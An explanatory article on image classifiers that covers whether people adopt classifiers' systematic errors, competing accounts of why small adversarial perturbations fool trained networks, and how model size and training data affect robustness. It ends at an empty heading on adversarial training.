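# Whether people adopt the systematic errors of the image classifiers they rely on

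## What would it mean for a person to adopt a classifier's errors?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Biologists use classifiers to sort photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis from medical images. Some of a classifier's mistakes are systematic, meaning that it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer for the same kind of picture. In many such settings, a person checks the classifier's answer or makes the final decision. That person may accept a wrong answer while it is on the screen, but they adopt the error only if they carry it over into later work without the classifier. Adoption is hard to establish because several other things can lead a person to the same wrong answers.

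### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for classifiers, therefore consists of 150,528 numbers. The classifier puts these numbers through a long series of simple calculations to produce one raw score for each category. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual last step, in which a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw score for category k is z_k, its share is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j. The classifier's answer is the category with the largest share. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers often use for testing, has 1,000 categories. A classifier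 built for it returns one of those 1,000 answers even when the picture shows none of them.

The calculations depend on a great many adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. Developers collect pictures that people have already labelled. They also choose a loss function ℓ, which takes a high value when the program's output is far from the correct label. Training then searches for the classifier f with the lowest average loss over N pictures, in the form that Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, give:

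(1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is a picture and y_i is its label. The formula has no term for the object itself, so using any pixel feature that correlates with the right label in the training pictures can lower the loss, whether the feature belongs to the object or to the scene around it.

CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, learns from pictures paired with text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each category and returning the closest match.

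### Systematic errors and random slips

A systematic error is a mistake that a classifier makes regularly on a definable kind of input, whereas a random slip cannot be predicted from any describable property of the picture. Even a random slip will normally recur if a trained classifier processes the same file again, so the test of a systematic error is whether the mistake extends to new pictures of the same kind.

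One everyday error is labelling an object by its background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used image-editing models to place 33 kinds of object against 20 backgrounds, then made versions in which the object fills less of the frame. CLIP labelled one picture of an African elephant correctly, but when the same elephant appeared smaller, with a railway track in the scene, CLIP labelled it "freight car". It labelled a barn spider on a beach as a crab. Across all the pictures with a railway track, the most frequent labels included bullet train and freight car, although the only rail vehicle among the 33 objects was an electric locomotive.

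On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Agarwal and colleagues traced only 9.1% of CLIP's mistakes to the background, compared with 46.6% to confusion between look-alikes such as the chimpanzee and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. The background's share rose to 15.6% on pictures with edited backgrounds, and to 33.9% when the object was also small. An error that is rare overall can still be easy to predict for someone who knows which pictures cause it.

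Other evidence also suggests that the surroundings matter. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut out objects before classifying them, accuracy rose on five sets of pictures with misleading backgrounds. The gain depends on picking out the right object, though, and one of their two methods uses the correct label to do so. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial program recognised cows on an alpine pasture but missed them on a beach. The paper's own classifier for wildlife cameras mislabelled 19% of pictures from camera locations included in its training data and 41% of pictures from new locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these rates to 8% and 20%. A gap remained, so the wider scene probably explains only part of the difference.

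Regular mistakes also have sources other than scenery. *From What to How* (2025) describes more than 220 failures of CLIP models, of four recurring kinds: category names with two meanings ("crane" may mean a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", written words inside the picture, and visual features that merely tend to appear with the object.

All of these arise unintentionally. An adversarial input, by contrast, is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it while people still see what it shows. In a well-known 2014 demonstration, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which changed the classifier's answer to "gibbon" although people still saw a panda. The pattern looked like noise, but the researchers had calculated it from the classifier to produce an error. This example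 differs from the beach example in a way that matters for a human user, who can see the beach but not the pattern on the panda.

### Four explanations for the same wrong answer

Suppose a volunteer sorts photographs of small animals with the help of a classifier that labels spiders on beaches as crabs. One day the volunteer writes "crab" under a photograph of a spider.

The volunteer may simply be following, that is, giving the machine's wrong answer while it is displayed. One reason for following is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. To detect following, an experimenter shows comparable people the same photographs with and without the machine's label and checks whether they give more wrong answers when the label is present. A volunteer who is only following will write "spider" again as soon as the label is removed.

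A person has adopted a classifier's systematic error if they make it when deciding without the classifier, and do so more often than comparable people who never used it. Suppose a classifier tends to label beach spiders as crabs. Volunteers who had used it would show adoption if, with no label visible, they called beach spiders crabs more often than volunteers who had always worked alone. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the volunteers now see the animals differently, have picked up a rule of thumb (such as that small animals with many legs on sand are crabs), or have just got used to giving a certain answer.

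Deskilling is a general loss of unaided performance after a period of using an aid, whatever errors the aid makes. A volunteer who is out of practice will mistake some beach spiders for crabs, but will also mistake crabs for spiders and moths for butterflies, including in photographs that the machine always labelled correctly. The sign of deskilling is therefore a rise in errors across many kinds of picture, with no particular tendency towards the machine's mistakes. Even a machine that made no errors could cause deskilling, but it would give people no errors to adopt.

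The volunteer may also have made this mistake all along. A small animal on sand is hard to identify, perhaps for people as well as classifiers. Training could also produce some overlap, since people supply many of the labels and a classifier can reproduce their mistakes. However, Liu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on people's faulty labels still erred more like one another than like people. Measuring how often people who have never used the classifier err on the same photographs would settle the matter.

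Several of these can be true of one person at once. A volunteer might partly share the classifier's error from the start, show more of it while relying on the classifier, and keep a little of that increase afterwards.

### How an experiment can isolate adoption

If regular users of the classifier, tested without it, label 30% of beach spiders as crabs, that figure alone isn't evidence that they adopted its error, because people who never used it might do the same. The experimenter also needs a comparison group that works without the classifier. Participants are assigned to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use a classifier may be less skilled or less confident than people who don't. Testing the same people before and after they use the classifier is a weaker substitute, because practice and fatigue also change performance.

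The experimenter also has to know exactly which errors belong to the classifier. The simplest solution is to invent a classifier whose labels are wrong on one known kind of image and right on all the others. The aided group works with these labels for a period, then decides without them. If a study leaves out this unaided phase, the aided group may make more errors only because they are following the labels they are shown.

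The last requirement is to compare the groups only on the images the classifier tends to get wrong. If these make up 5 of the 25 images in the unaided phase, and the aided group's error rate is 20 percentage points higher on them and no different on the rest, the difference over all 25 images is only 4 points. A slight loss of skill on every kind of image would produce the same overall difference.

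Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran an experiment of this kind. Participants classified squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, which stood for tissue samples. Samples with more dark cells than light ones were positive for an invented disease, and the rest were negative. For half of the participants, the colours were reversed. Everyone practised until they could apply the rule. The experimenters then randomly assigned 100 people to work with the recommendations of a fictitious AI and 99 to work without them. The first phase had 60 samples, and the AI mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and labelled the other 50 correctly. If its ten errors had been scattered over the 60 samples, the AI would have been equally accurate, but participants would have had no pattern to adopt. In the second phase, both groups classified 25 samples without labels,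 and the aided group continued to make more of the AI's errors than the unaided group did.

The samples with 60% dark cells help distinguish between two explanations of such a result. Their majority is as narrow as in the samples with 40% dark cells, where most cells are light, but the AI labelled them correctly. Vicente and Matute raise the possibility that people who have relied on an AI are slow to return to careful, effortful work when it is removed. If this alone explained the result, these people should make errors on both kinds of sample, whereas people who have adopted the AI's error should make errors only on the kind it mislabelled. The second phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These have no correct answer, so if the aided group labelled them "positive" more often than the unaided group did, that would suggest that the error had spread beyond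 the images on which the AI made it.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. Each entry gives the aided group's error rate relative to the unaided group's.

| Explanation | Problem images, label on display | Problem images, unaided phase | Other images, unaided phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Higher | Same | Same |
| Adoption | Usually higher | Higher | Same |
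| Deskilling | No clear prediction | Higher | Higher |
| Shared from the start | Same, with errors in both groups | Same, with errors in both groups | Same |

### Error consistency

People and machines can share errors to varying degrees from the start. Measuring this overlap requires a correction for chance, because two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images by chance alone. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which measures how much more often two observers err on the same images than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

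Each answer counts only as right or wrong. If the observers are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images, and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, compares this with the agreement that actually occurred:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

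A value of 0 means that the observers agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A negative value means that they agree less often than chance.

If a person and a machine are each right on 90% of images, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If their observed agreement is 0.91, then κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Out of 1,000 images, each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 10 images, but here they are both wrong on 55. For comparison, *LAION-C* (2025), a test of vision models on images unlike their training data, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

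*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same agreement. A κ of 0.5 is what one would see if the person copied half of the machine's answers. It is not evidence of copying, because two observers who have never met can reach 0.5 if both have trouble with blurred images. Testing for adoption with κ requires the same experimental design as with any other measure, a comparison between aided and unaided people after the machine has been removed.

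κ has other limitations. It is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong, so a person who writes "scorpion" under the beach spider counts as agreeing with a machine that answered "crab". Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. If the machine is right on 90% of images and the person on 99%, κ cannot exceed about 0.17, even when the machine also gets wrong every image that the person does. The estimate is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 images the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2, and they recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and accuracies of around 75%. The unaided phase in Vicente and Matute's experiment had 25 images. For a study of that size, it is more practical to measure people's error rate on the one kind of image that the machine gets wrong. κ is better suited to large collections that people and machines have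 classified separately.

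## Why can small changes to an image still fool a trained classifier?

Some classifier errors are easy to explain, as when a program labels a spider a crab because the picture shows a beach. The panda labeled a "gibbon" is harder to explain, because the pattern added to the image looks nothing like a gibbon. Researchers have offered several explanations since 2013 and still disagree. Part of the disagreement matters for people who work with classifiers, because if the error comes from real regularities in the training pictures, other observers who learn from those pictures might make it too. An error caused by a quirk in one program's internal numbers would be limited to that program.

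### What counts as an attack

Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, let c be its correct category, and let f(x) be the classifier's answer. An attack is a list of changes δ, one for each number in the picture, that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on it. Two norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in its range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it lets an attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little. Neither norm accounts for what people see. Researchers choose a small ε because they expect that people will still recognise the object.

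This is an untargeted attack, for which any wrong answer is enough. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer t, so its first condition is f(x + δ) = t. The attack success rate is the share of attacked pictures on which the attack achieves its goal.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and that no attack within the limit can make it mislabel. Nobody can try every possible δ, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures on which all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the result can only overstate the true figure, because someone may later find a better attack.

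To find δ, attackers usually calculate a gradient. For each number in the picture, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method raises every number whose increase would raise the loss and lowers the others, all by the full limit and in a single step:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of ℓ(f(x), c) with respect to x)

In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes many smaller steps instead, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds the limit.

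### Many tiny changes that add up

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that small changes to an image can fool a trained classifier. The following year Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who produced the panda example, proposed that this happens largely because the effects of many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the classifier's output.

Suppose that a classifier computes a category's raw score by multiplying each number in the picture by a weight and adding up the products. For the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 picture, let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each number by 1/255, the smallest step on the usual scale. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every product is positive and the score rises by

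150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the products cancel out. The typical effect is then

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The softmax function turns differences between raw scores into ratios. Adding 5.9 to a category's score therefore multiplies its share by e^5.9, or about 365, relative to any category whose score stays the same. Adding 0.015 multiplies it by 1.015. This is why ordinary camera noise can be harmless while a calculated pattern of the same strength changes the answer. The effect also depends on the number of inputs. In a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers, the aligned change would add only 0.12 to the score.

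Real classifiers have many layers with non-linear steps between them, so the argument applies only if scores still change almost linearly within the limit. If they did, the one-step attack would be the best possible, because no other change within an L∞ limit raises a linear score as much. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against near-linearity. With a limit of 16/255, one step fooled ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on 49.2% of pictures, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%. Salvatore and colleagues also treat the advantage of repeated steps as a weakness of the linear account. A linear approximation may work better at smaller limits, but even there the account does not explain why training should produce weights that line up with patterns meaningless to people.

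### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for an explanation in the training images. Anything that predicts the label can lower the loss, so a classifier may learn a faint texture as readily as a dog's ears, even though no person would notice the texture.

In their framework, a feature is any function g that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Take two categories with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale g so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × g(x) is positive, meaning that g tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst δ within the limit for every picture:

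average over pictures of [the minimum over δ of y × g(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is fragile. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with changes people don't see.

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could learn anything from fragile features alone. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a new category, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to that category, and changed the label to match. For example, a dog picture with an invisible change towards "frog" was labelled a frog. To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

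When the new categories were chosen at random, the fresh classifier got 63.3% of the test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures. In a stricter version, each category had a fixed substitute, so that all dogs were relabeled as frogs, for instance. A classifier that learned the visible features would then call real dogs frogs, but the fresh classifier still got 43.7% right. On larger pictures from a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right with random categories and 64.4% with fixed substitutes. Only the attack patterns linked the altered dogs to real frogs, so those patterns must have contained something that real frogs have in common.

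In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features instead. They started with a classifier that had been trained on attacked images to make it more resistant. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until this classifier's internal values for the two were similar. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy on normal images and considerable accuracy on attacked ones. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary classifier to adjust the pictures, the resulting classifier was accurate on normal images but had almost no resistance to attack. A classifier's vulnerability can therefore depend on its training pictures, even when the type of classifier and the training method stay the same.

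In a published reply, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh showed that the attack can carry a trace of visible features into the randomly relabelled set, which might account for a small part of the 63.3%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the fixed substitutes rule this out, because visible features there favour the wrong category. In another reply, Eric Wallace suggested that the fresh classifier was in effect copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but said copying could produce correct answers on new pictures only if the copied features were useful for classifying them.

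Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained separately on the same pictures, still tended towards the right answer. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time. They produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. He then used his attacks to repeat the relabelling experiment with fixed substitutes. The resulting classifier got 2.5% of ordinary pictures right and gave the substitute category for 75.9%. It had learned the visible features under the wrong names, which suggests that these attacks exploited quirks of a single classifier.

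Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary attacks also complicates the original result. Under the same limit, the fresh classifier got 23.7% right and gave the substitute category for 40.4%, so the visible features influenced it more. With an L2 limit, it got 33.2% right and gave the substitute category for 27.3%, so the fragile features influenced it more. The classifier clearly learned something from fragile features in both cases, but how much they influence it relative to visible ones depends on how the experimenter makes the attacks.

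He also built a set of images with no fragile features by any definition he considered reasonable. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images had wrong labels. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule separates them even under changes of 0.9. A classifier trained on these images was robust after one pass through them. After it had trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, it failed on almost every test image under changes of 0.01.

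Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such cases exist and said they had never meant to attribute every attack to useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls attacks that don't directly use features of the data "adversarial bugs". Researchers also disagree about the fragile features themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, because a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them belong to things people see, such as a small but telling part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a person could look straight at the source of an error without noticing the detail the classifier relied on.

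### Why one altered picture fools many classifiers

An attacker who has no access to a classifier can calculate a change on a similar one and hope that it also fools the target. Wang and colleagues measured how often this works on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with changes limited to 16/255. They calculated every attack on ResNet-50 and tested the altered pictures on other classifiers. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a different internal design. The table gives the share of altered pictures that each classifier mislabelled.

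| Attack calculated on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| GRA, one of the stronger transfer methods | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one makes the attack much stronger against ResNet-50 but weaker against the other models, probably because the extra steps fit the change to peculiarities of ResNet-50. The bottom row shows that an attacker can avoid much of this loss of strength against the other models, although ViT remains harder to fool.

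If fragile features come from the pictures, attacks should transfer between classifiers. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures will probably learn some of the same features, and a change that reverses those features will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five designs of classifier on the relabelled set with fixed substitutes, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from the set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's attacks, though five designs is a small sample. Nakkiran's result also fits this pattern, since his attacks hardly transferred and a new classifier trained on them learned almost nothing about the true categories.

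### Features that share space

The fragile-feature account is about the data and doesn't explain what happens inside the network. Since 2022, several researchers have developed an account of one possible mechanism. A neural network passes a picture through layers, each of which holds a list of numbers. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of those numbers. A layer with 512 numbers can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, uses such a layer to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories, so some directions must overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

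Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, express the effect on the reading of feature j as follows:

reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i

Here a_i is the strength of feature i in the picture and v_i is its direction. The product v_i · v_j measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap, and is zero when they are at right angles. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can increase it by slightly activating many features. If 200 features each have a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.05 with feature j, they add 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for feature j, even though that feature is absent. As in the linear account, many small contributions add up, but here the overlaps determine which changes work.

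Stevinson and colleagues first tried this in small artificial networks, where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. The attacks they found by gradient search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions, and random directions scored about 0). When they gave a network as many internal numbers as categories, so that nothing had to overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

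When the inputs varied independently, these separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to another. When the inputs varied together in a fixed cycle, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. These results fit well with the idea that shared data leads to shared weaknesses. They also suggest that attacks sometimes fail to transfer because overlaps that help an attack in one network can work against it in another.

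The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the answer, then used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the scores of categories other than the original and the new one. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two numbers in the narrow layer, but only 0.16 with ten, one for each category. The closest match therefore came from a much less accurate classifier, which got 58.7% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten numbers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and accept that other causes can too.

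Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial networks, they showed that increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and that training them on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the second effect, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition in a full-size network. They also had to estimate superposition indirectly, from how accurately a second network could reconstruct the first one's internal activity from a limited number of features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, unaltered pictures activated about 126 of these features on average, compared with about 351 for pictures altered in repeated steps. This increase would be expected if attacks work through interference, but it doesn't establish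 how much of the vulnerability interference accounts for.

### The size of the region that counts as "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues approach the problem from the space of all possible pictures. A picture with D numbers is a point in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and nearly every point in that cube looks like coloured noise. For a category c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all points to which the network gives a probability above p₀, which is normally 0.9:

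{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀}

They sample from this set by search. Each search starts from random noise, moves the picture step by step in the direction that raises the probability of c, resets any value outside the range 0 to 1, and stops when the probability passes the threshold. They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways.

The participation ratio depends on how the samples vary. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, which are at right angles to one another, then

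participation ratio = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The value is 20 if the variance is split equally among twenty directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbours method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so the high values in the table are lower bounds.

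| Set of pictures | Numbers per picture | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one category | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Larger photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

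The ordinary classifier labelled 94.78% of test pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%. The pattern also appears in CLIP, which has no fixed list of categories. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at a similarity score of 0.6 between the picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of meaningless letters gave a set with about as many dimensions as the real phrases did.

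Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently classify exponentially more images as cats than people would, which they call exponential misalignment. This would explain why small changes can fool a classifier. A set of "cat" images that extends in almost every direction comes close to every possible image, including every photograph of a dog, so a small change is enough to move a dog photograph into the set.

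They work this out for a simple shape, an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random in the cube. For a random point x, the expected squared distance to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from the fact that the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend, and it shrinks steadily as d grows. The second covers any remaining distance along the directions in which it does.

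For D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, compared with 512 between two random points. For full-dimensional ellipsoids with the radii they chose, between 6 and 30, the formula gives only about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Both 50 and 11 are too large for a standard attack, which changes all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 and so produces a squared distance of about 3. The model explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but it doesn't reproduce the small distances at which real attacks succeed.

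Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust classifiers had lower-dimensional sets, which lay further from random starting points. The squared distance was around 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Samples from most of the sets looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. For example, one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced horses, dogs and deer from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

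Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks. But the two accounts may be compatible, because a classifier that responds to thousands of faint patterns would accept pictures that vary in thousands of ways.

### Is the number of dimensions the cause?

The comparison with people is uneven because Salvatore and colleagues sample from everything the network accepts, including noise, but use natural photographs to represent everything a person accepts. People still recognise a cat when slight noise alters every pixel, so the set of pictures a person would call a cat extends at least a little in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, it therefore has as many dimensions as the network's set.

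This objection matters little for the participation ratio. Suppose the colour values in a set of photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the ratio for the set is 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 5 of the 255 steps, raises the ratio only to about 10.1. Noise five times as strong raises it to about 13. The ratio reflects where most of the variation lies, so the gap between photographs and networks remains very large. The objection does weaken the inference from dimension to volume. If both sets extend in every direction, the network's is larger because it extends further in most of them, and counting dimensions alone doesn't show how much larger it is.

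Another problem is that if an ordinary classifier becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, the search ends with a sample that is still almost the same noise. A million untouched noise pictures would have a participation ratio of 1/(1/3,072 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063, nearly identical to the 3,060 that Salvatore and colleagues measured. Their measurement does show that pictures the network confidently accepts lie very close to random points throughout the cube, but this is much the same fact as the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. The search method also partly produces the correlation between dimension and distance, because a short search results in both a small distance and a high dimension.

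Robust accuracy is measured with separate attacks on real photographs, so its correlation with dimension is better evidence. Salvatore and colleagues predicted this correlation, and it could have failed to appear. It still doesn't establish causation. Developers make networks robust mainly by training them on attacked images, which could independently reduce the number of dimensions and raise robust accuracy. The fixed threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7 to photographs they label correctly, so a search that has to reach 0.9 must go well beyond the level they need to recognise a real photograph.

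None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the number of dimensions. A direct test would reduce that number without training on attacked images, then measure whether robust accuracy rises.

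## How far have larger models, more data and training on attacked images reduced the problem?

Developers have two main ways to make a classifier harder to fool. They can build a larger model and train it on more pictures, or they can attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers for the attacked pictures. Both help, but researchers have mostly tested them on different problems. The main evidence below on size and data comes from visible alterations, such as blur or a pattern laid over the picture. People notice these but can usually still tell what the picture shows. Training on attacked pictures mainly targets small hidden changes like the one to the panda. A classifier that resists one kind of change may still fail on the other.

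### Larger models and more data

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, on six kinds of visible alteration. They changed colour, contrast and brightness at random. They covered pictures with two kinds of partly transparent mask, one of simple shapes such as circles and one of nested polygons. They also pasted objects onto black or patterned backgrounds, added damage such as noise, blur and weather effects, and replaced photographs with paintings, sketches and embroideries. None of these alterations required knowledge of the classifier's internal numbers.

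Their attack success rate is the share of pictures that a model labelled correctly at first and mislabelled after the alteration. The overall rate for a model is the average over the six kinds. A line fitted to the 36 models relates this rate, in per cent, to the amount of training data:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Ten times as much data therefore goes with a success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. The line gives about 36% at 1.2 million images and about 23% at 22 billion. It reaches 10% only at about 2.6 × 10^14 images, roughly 12,000 times the largest collection in the study. This calculation illustrates how slowly the rate falls as data grows, but it is not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the line holds so far beyond the data, and the models trained on more images also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59).

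Model size is more strongly related to the success rate. In a separate fit, models with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) had a success rate about 13.4 points lower. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and size together, the reduction for tenfold more parameters was still 12.5 points, but the reduction for tenfold more data shrank to 0.46 points.

The joint fit may understate the effect of more data. Two CLIP models in the study share a design and a method of selecting pictures from the web, but one trained on 400 million pictures and the other on 2.5 billion. The attack's overall success rate was 27.1% against the first and 24.3% against the second, equivalent to a drop of about 3.5 points for a tenfold increase in data. This is only one pair, and the model with more data did worse under two of the seven polygon masks.

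The choice of training images probably matters as well. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The trend line for data predicts about 30% for a dataset of that size, and the trend line for model size predicts about 20%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close to DINOv2-G but did not beat it.

A low average can also hide a serious weakness. One of the better CLIP models had an overall rate of 18.5%, but its rate was 2.3% for changes in colour saturation and 69.8% for the most opaque circles. For each of the 36 models, the most damaging alteration was one of the masks.

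People cope much better with these masks. Six volunteers labelled 25 pictures at each of four strengths of one polygon mask, including zero, and their accuracy was above 93% at every strength. They had unlimited time and chose among ten easily distinguished categories. Five models chose among the same ten categories, and under the strongest mask even the best model mislabelled about 13% of the pictures that people got right. This comparison is fairer than one between the volunteers' 93% and DINOv2-G's 10.3%, which is an average over many alterations and mostly involves 1,000 categories.

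More data can also help with difficult, unaltered photographs. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports results on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers trained on ImageNet got them wrong. A classifier trained only on ImageNet labelled 10.2% of them correctly, while one trained on about a billion Instagram pictures labelled 61.0% correctly. Some of the difference may come from the selection of photographs, which worked against ImageNet-trained classifiers in particular. The better result also came from the largest model in its family.

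### How adversarial training works

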